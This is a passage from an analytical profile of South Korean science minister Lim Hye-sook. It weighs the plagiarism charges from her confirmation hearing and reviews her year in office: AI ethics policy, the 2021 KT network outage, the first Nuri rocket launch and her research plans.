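|---|---|---|---|
| IP address lookup | January 2005 | Submitted July 2004, published November 2004 | Husband first, Lim second, student third |
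| Errors in H.264 video | December 2005 or January 2006 | January 2006 | Husband first, Lim third |
| Packet classification | December 2006 | Submitted March 2007, published September 2007 | Student first, with Lim as co-author |

Kim's *Amid Repeated 'Plagiarism' Allegations, Nominee Im Hye-sook Says "Not True"* set out the evidence on the first and last of these. Heo Eun-ah, a People Power Party lawmaker, said the lookup paper's explanation of its method was simply a Korean translation of the thesis, with the same formulas, definitions and notation. Her colleague Kim Young-sik found that the packet classification paper and the thesis shared four consecutive sentences, and that their conclusions differed by only a sentence or two.

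The joint statement of 6 May defined plagiarism as using another person's ideas, content or results without proper citation. By that standard, the charge over packet classification is weak. The student was the paper's first author, and Lim said openly that they had based it on the thesis. The lookup paper came out before the thesis, and the student was an author of both. Lim's team said the student had borrowed from the paper. But the dates can't prove who had the idea, because a student works on a thesis for months before submitting it.

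The video paper is harder to judge. Heo called it nearly identical to the thesis, whose title page is dated 2005. Lim replied, as Kim reports in *Candidate Im Hye-sook*, that this date was a mistake and that the student had submitted the thesis in January 2006, at about the same time as the disputed paper. The student had also submitted a journal paper as first author in October 2005. Lim said that plagiarism software found 18% similarity between her husband's paper and the thesis, and 4% between his paper and the student's journal paper.

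These figures count against the claim that the texts were nearly identical, although they come from Lim's side. But such software compares wording, so it can't show who did the research. According to Lim, her husband provided the main ideas, the mathematical analysis and the key code, and wrote the paper. If so, he deserved to be first author. The three organisations said that authors agree on the order of names among themselves and that outsiders can hardly intervene. That is true, but a student who needs a professor's approval for a degree is in a poor position to argue with the professor's husband about credit. None of these press reports quotes the students.

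The lawmakers also suggested that Lim had published students' work to justify government research money. She answered that she and her students were working on the same publicly funded project, which ran from 2004 to 2012, and that both the theses and the papers came from it. This is a reasonable answer, since funders normally expect papers from a project.

Lim cited the ethics manuals for science and engineering as support for the general practice. She probably meant the *Manual for Research and Publication Ethics in Science and Engineering* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2014) or another edition of it. The 2014 manual appeared about seven years after the last of the three papers, so it can support her account of the custom but can't have been the rule she followed at the time. Its publisher, the Korean Council of Science Editors, was also one of the three organisations that defended her. All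 three knew the custom well, but they were hardly neutral. They had held an emergency meeting after the hearing because they feared that, if the charge was accepted, people could call everyone in the field a plagiarist.

Kim Myung-jun, who chaired the council of heads of the research institutes, made a similar defence in The Asia Business Daily's *[Opinion] Hope for Swift Establishment of Leadership in Science and Technology Sector*. He wrote that two chapters of his own doctoral dissertation were reworked conference papers, but added that authors must disclose their sources. The overlap between Lim's papers and the theses is well documented, as is the joint work behind them, so theft is an unlikely explanation. Kim's condition would require the papers and theses to cite each other, and Lim doesn't say in her reported replies whether they did.

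## Her year as minister: AI, networks, space and research

Lim took office after a disputed appointment, with less than a year of Moon's term left. Much of the ministry's work was already planned or under way, and her first statements were mostly about finishing it.

On 19 April 2021, as she began preparing for her hearing, Lim said her two priorities were overcoming COVID-19 and completing the Korean New Deal, the investment programme that includes the Digital New Deal. Kim reported in *Im Hye-sook "Focus on Overcoming COVID-19 and Completing the Korean New Deal"* that Lim also wanted a Korean vaccine as soon as possible and promised to look at how digital technology could help women's careers.

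At her inauguration on 14 May, Lim set out four tasks. The first was a faster move to a digital society because, she said, the frontrunner takes everything in digital markets. The others were research for a new era (climate, space, biotechnology and semiconductor materials), the training of scientists and engineers, and a more inclusive society. According to Kim's *Minister Lim Hye-sook of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, she told her staff to "push forward existing policies with greater speed".

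### AI and digital policy

Lim's predecessor, Choi Ki-young, presented the ministry's main plan for dealing with AI's risks on 13 May 2021, the day before she took office. The plan followed a scandal over ScatterLab's chatbot Iruda, which Cha describes in *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'*. The startup had trained Iruda on private messages without the users' consent, and it closed the service within weeks amid complaints about hate speech and leaked personal data.

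The plan's full text, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021), published jointly by several ministries (관계부처 합동), also gives the dates of the policies it built on. Only the last two entries below come from Lim's term.

| Date | Policy | In Lim's term? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | National AI strategy | No |
| July 2020 | Digital New Deal | No |
| December 2020 | AI ethics standards | No |
| December 2020 | Roadmap for AI laws and regulations | No |
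| 13 May 2021 | Strategy for trustworthy AI | No, by one day |
| November 2021 | Self-checklist on AI ethics, presented at a seminar | Yes |
| February 2022 | AI Ethics Policy Forum | Yes |

The ethics standards consist of three principles (human dignity, the common good and the proper purpose of technology) and ten requirements, including privacy, accountability and transparency. The 2021 strategy was meant to put them into practice in three steps. Developers would get a guidebook, then a procedure for testing a product against it, and finally a certificate for products that passed. Industry associations would issue the certificates voluntarily, starting with products such as smart speakers and chatbots. The government would consider its own certificate only for fields like medicine and transport, where a mistake can injure people.

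The strategy also proposed requiring companies to tell users when a service relies on high-risk AI. Cha reported that users would then be able to refuse the service, ask for an explanation and object to the result, but the strategy itself leaves all three rights for study in the medium and long term.

Companies can ignore a voluntary scheme, but the ministry defended it by arguing that the market was young, that products differed too much for one set of rules, and that companies such as Kakao and Naver were already writing their own principles. A survey cited in the strategy weakens this argument. Respondents thought AI needed government regulation and did not think regulation would hold the technology back. Only 55 of 456 said they would leave an important personal decision to AI.

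The research money was modest too. Over five years from 2022, the plan set aside 45 billion won for making AI explain its decisions and 20 billion won for reducing bias. A programme on resistance to attacks had yet to be costed. The two sums average 13 billion won a year, or about 0.06% of the 23.5 trillion won in the government's draft research budget for 2022.

Under Lim, the ministry carried out parts of this strategy, which had called for a checklist and a place for public discussion. It presented the self-checklist at the seminar covered in The Asia Business Daily's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*. The forum began three months later, and participants at its second meeting discussed a checklist for ScatterLab's chatbot, according to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. The roadmap divided 30 tasks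 among several ministries, and 26 of the 38 measures in them were due in 2021 or 2022, the years in which Lim served.

Lim herself said little about AI's risks. In her reported remarks as nominee, at her inauguration, at her January 2022 press conference and at her farewell, she described AI as a growing industry or a technology in which South Korea must compete. None of these remarks mentions bias, privacy or misuse, though she may have discussed them elsewhere. The ministry's clearest statement on these subjects during her term came from an official, Park Yoon-kyu, who told the November seminar that trust in AI must come before the development of the industry, citing privacy violations and deepfake crimes.

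Lim most wanted visible results from the Digital New Deal. In AI, the programme mainly paid for data and computing power that companies could not afford alone. According to the strategy, a public platform called AI Hub was to offer 1,300 kinds of training data by 2025 and already supplied 30.6 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). About 294,000 people used it from 2018 to 2020, before Lim took office. In Kim's reports of her press conference and farewell, she gave no figure for the programme's AI spending, so her claims about it are hard to check.

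South Korea promulgated its AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, to take effect a year later, according to Shin & Kim's *과기정통부 국정 핵심과제 3차 국민보고 관련 시사점* (2025). There is no evidence that Lim was involved. In 2026 the ministry drew up new ethics principles that continue the 2020 standards, and The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) repeated the old objection.

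### The KT network failure

The main emergency of her year as minister involved routing, her own research field. At about 11:16 a.m. on 25 October 2021, the internet service of KT, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies, began to fail nationwide. Kang reported in *KT apologizes for network outage* (2021) that about 14.3 million people lost their connections. Schools, businesses and hospitals were among those affected. KT first blamed a cyberattack. It finished restoring service at 12:45 p.m., after 89 minutes.

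The ministry traced the failure to an "exit" command left out when workers were replacing a router in Busan, as Cha explains in *89-Minute KT Communication Disruption*. Routers inside a network use a protocol called IS-IS to exchange information about available paths. A second protocol, BGP, handles the much larger number of routes to and from other networks. The command should have ended the IS-IS part of the router's settings. Without it, the router sent BGP's routes through IS-IS, which normally carries about 10,000 entries and now received tens of thousands more. Routers elsewhere began to choose wrong paths.

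The faster table searches Lim had worked on would not have helped KT, because the information routers use to build their tables was wrong.

Television and telephone services ran on separate networks but were also disrupted. Customers restarted their devices or switched to calls and texts, and the extra traffic overloaded those networks.

The ministry put most of the blame for the outage on KT's management. KT had approved the work for between 1 and 6 a.m. on 26 October, but its staff and the subcontractor agreed to do it during the day on the 25th because they preferred working then. No KT manager was present, and the router stayed connected to the live network throughout. The command was already missing from the written script, and KT's checks, which people did by eye, had not caught the omission. KT had a safeguard to stop routing errors from spreading in its core and relay networks, but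 not at the edges, as Cha and Koo report in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Emergency Briefing on KT Communication Outage*.

Lim went to KT's control centre in Gwacheon the next day. She apologised to the public and promised an inspection team, Cha reported in *Minister Lim Hye-sook of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. She also told KT to settle its compensation standards quickly and prevent a repeat, according to Cha's *Minister Im Hye-sook Urges KT to Quickly Discuss Compensation Standards*. Her second vice-minister, Cho Kyeong-sik, presented the findings on 29 October.

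The remedies took longer, and the ministry did not announce its Network Stability Assurance Plan until 29 December. The plan, which Koo outlines in *Establishment of Backup and Roaming Systems Between Telecom Operators*, provided for tighter central control of work on networks, changes to network structure, and backup arrangements between companies. The backup arrangements mattered because the existing policy, which let customers of a failed network switch to a rival's, had not worked in October. In February 2022 the ministry told 11 operators to submit their own plans, the reporter Lim Hye-seon writes in *Government Receives Network Stability Implementation Plans from Telecom Companies*.

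In April the government amended its telecommunications disaster plan to have major operators introduce systems for testing changes before they went live. It made allowances for smaller companies because of the cost. Detailed guidelines on running a network followed only in November 2022, six months after Lim left.

Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, argued that scolding KT and making it pay would not be enough, since the failure had shown how easily an enemy could bring the country down. He wanted audit committees with the power to check regularly that operators followed their own rules. Heo Sung-wook, a ministry official, compared KT's conduct to ignoring a traffic light and said the ministry was discussing whether to regulate such work by law. The plan and the April amendment partly addressed Lim Jong-in's concern, though they dealt more with equipment and procedures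 than with audits.

Compensation was the weakest part of the outcome. KT offered up to 40 billion won (about $34 million), Kim reported in *KT to pay W40 bil. in compensation for network outage* (2021). That is about 2,800 won, or less than $2.50, for each of the 14.3 million people. Critics called it grossly insufficient. Lim had pressed KT for clear standards, but according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecoms to Compensate 10 Times for Outages Under 2 Hours*, the three big operators did not extend their tenfold compensation to outages of under two hours until 2023, during a Fair Trade Commission review.

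### Space: the Artemis Accords and the first Nuri launch

Ten days after taking office, Lim signed the Artemis Accords for South Korea, which became the tenth country to join. The accords set out principles for countries that take part in NASA's programme to return to the Moon. They build on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and cover matters such as openness about missions and the release of scientific data. NASA's *Republic of Korea Joins List of Nations to Sign Artemis Accords* dates the signing to 24 May, while SpaceNews (2021) gives 27 May. NASA's date is more likely to be right because NASA runs the programme.

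Lim said that exploration had to be transparent, responsible and international. She probably did little more than sign the agreement. Moon and US President Joe Biden had agreed on closer cooperation in space at a summit on 21 May, and SpaceNews described the signing as a follow-up. In a second agreement, on satellite navigation, the United States promised to support a Korean version of GPS, which South Korea planned to complete by 2035 at a cost of 4 trillion won.

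Nuri, the first rocket South Korea had built entirely with its own technology, was also well advanced when she arrived. Its development had begun in 2010. The three-stage rocket is 47 metres tall. On 21 October 2021, four days before the KT failure, it lifted off from the Naro Space Center carrying a 1.5-tonne block of metal in place of a satellite.

Most of the flight went well. The engineers had worried most about the first stage, where four engines had to fire together, but it produced the planned 300 tonnes of thrust. All the stages separated, and the rocket reached its target altitude of 700 km. But the third-stage engine burned for 475 seconds instead of 521, according to Kim in *Ministry of Science and ICT "Successful Normal Flight"*. The payload never reached the 7.5 km a second it needed to stay in orbit, and it fell into the sea south of Australia.

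When reporters asked whether the launch had succeeded or failed, Lim said it was "one step away", Kim reported in *Issue in 7t-class Engine of 3rd Stage*. By the end of December, an investigation by the ministry and the Korea Aerospace Research Institute (KARI) had found the cause, which Kim describes in *The '36 Seconds' of Fate*. The third stage carried a helium tank inside its liquid oxygen tank. A liquid pushes a submerged object upwards, and the push grows stronger as a rocket accelerates. The designers had not allowed enough for this, and 36 seconds after launch the helium tank broke loose from its mount. It bent the pipes around it, helium leaked, and the oxygen tank cracked. The engine then ran short of oxygen and shut down.

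Lim's description was fair for the flight as a whole, since a single fault had spoiled it. But the fault was in the design, so a second rocket built the same way would probably have failed too. This made the investigation more important than the argument over what to call the result. The second Nuri put its satellites into orbit on 21 June 2022, six weeks after Lim left office. The programme had cost 1.95 trillion won by then, according to *Korea becomes 7th nation to independently launch satellite into space* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2022). Her ministry helped to find the fault, but most of the credit belongs to engineers who had worked on the rocket for over a decade.

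The sharpest criticism of space policy during her term concerned what would follow the Nuri rocket. In June 2021 the government excluded a 1.5 trillion won programme to improve the rocket from its draft 2022 research budget, Kim reported in *Performance Improvement R&D Budget of 1.5 Trillion Won Excluded*. It kept the money for four more Nuri rockets of the existing design, but more than 300 engineers at the companies involved faced years with little development work. President Moon had promised a lunar landing by 2030 on a Korean rocket, and the existing Nuri was too weak for that.

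The ministry and KARI had themselves proposed an upgrade that would let Nuri lift 2.8 tonnes instead of 1.5, but some members of the committee reviewing the plan reportedly found it too timid and wanted a leap towards reusable rockets like SpaceX's. An official at one research institute thought this was unrealistic and likened it to demanding a luxury car from someone who can barely build a basic one. Kim's article has no reply from the ministry. After the October launch, Lim said that a new feasibility study of an improved Nuri was being planned and that the project would go ahead.

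She was more careful about a separate space agency, which the critics also wanted. She agreed that the country needed a dedicated body with expertise and continuity, but would not say when or how it might get one.

### Research policy

Lim made her first outside visit as minister on 20 May 2021, to Kyungpook National University in Daegu. She visited a laboratory where an accident had happened in December 2019, reviewed the measures to prevent another and called for support for the victims. She also met young researchers to discuss safety and working conditions, then visited the Korea Brain Research Institute. In *Lim Hye-sook of the Ministry of Science and ICT's First External Visit*, Kim interpreted the trip partly as an attempt to overcome the doubts raised by her hearing. The trip was a sensible choice for a former dean of engineering, but the report of the visit mentions no new funding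 or safety rules.

At her inauguration, Lim said that researchers needed freedom and stability now that the R&D budget was reaching 100 trillion won. That figure must have included company spending, because the government's own draft for 2022 was about 23.5 trillion. She also called for "bold and challenging" investment, and the decision on Nuri a few weeks later was an awkward start.

Heo Hwan-il, a professor at Chungnam National University, blamed the way the government approves large projects. Each must first pass a feasibility study, so a team can finish one rocket and then wait years for permission to start the next. Heo wanted core work, such as engine development, to continue as ordinary research without such a study.

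Lim gave her fullest statement of research policy at a press conference on 27 January 2022, which Kim covered in *Minister Lim Hye-sook of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. She promised to concentrate on the essential strategic technologies the government had announced at the end of 2021, which included AI, semiconductors, batteries, hydrogen, quantum technology and space. She argued that other countries now treated advanced technology as a matter of security as well as trade, so South Korea needed "technological sovereignty".

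She proposed special laws to support these technologies and closer research ties with the United States. She also proposed a Korean version of DARPA, the American defence agency known for funding risky projects, which could have addressed some of the complaints about slow and cautious funding. She promised support designed for women scientists, a single system for managing research across ministries, and help for young people through data vouchers, startup camps and access to the state research institutes.

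The whole government chose the technologies during her year in office. The rest was still mostly plans, and she had little more than three months left to carry them out. Kim's report gives no budget for any of these plans.

### Her farewell account

In her farewell speech on 9 May 2022, Lim called her term the most challenging and rewarding year of her life. According to Kim's *Minister Lim Hye-sook's Farewell Address from the Ministry of Science and ICT*, she listed her achievements as the response to COVID-19, the first Nuri launch, the Digital New Deal, the choice of ten strategic technologies and new policies for young people.

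She did not overstate her part in the first three. She compared carrying on the Digital New Deal to taking over a baton, and she hoped that the second Nuri launch would overcome the limits of the first, which it did. On COVID-19, she spoke of using science and digital technology to ease people's difficulties. The reported speech does not include any mention of the Korean vaccine she had wanted when she was a nominee.

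Lim's strongest claim is the selection of strategic technologies, because the government made it while she was minister. The value of that selection depended on laws and funding that her successors would have to secure. The policies for young people are harder to judge, since she did not say how many they had reached.

Kim's account of the speech does not mention the KT failure. This is surprising, because the new rules for network operators are the clearest example of a policy that Lim's ministry both started and largely put in place during her year.
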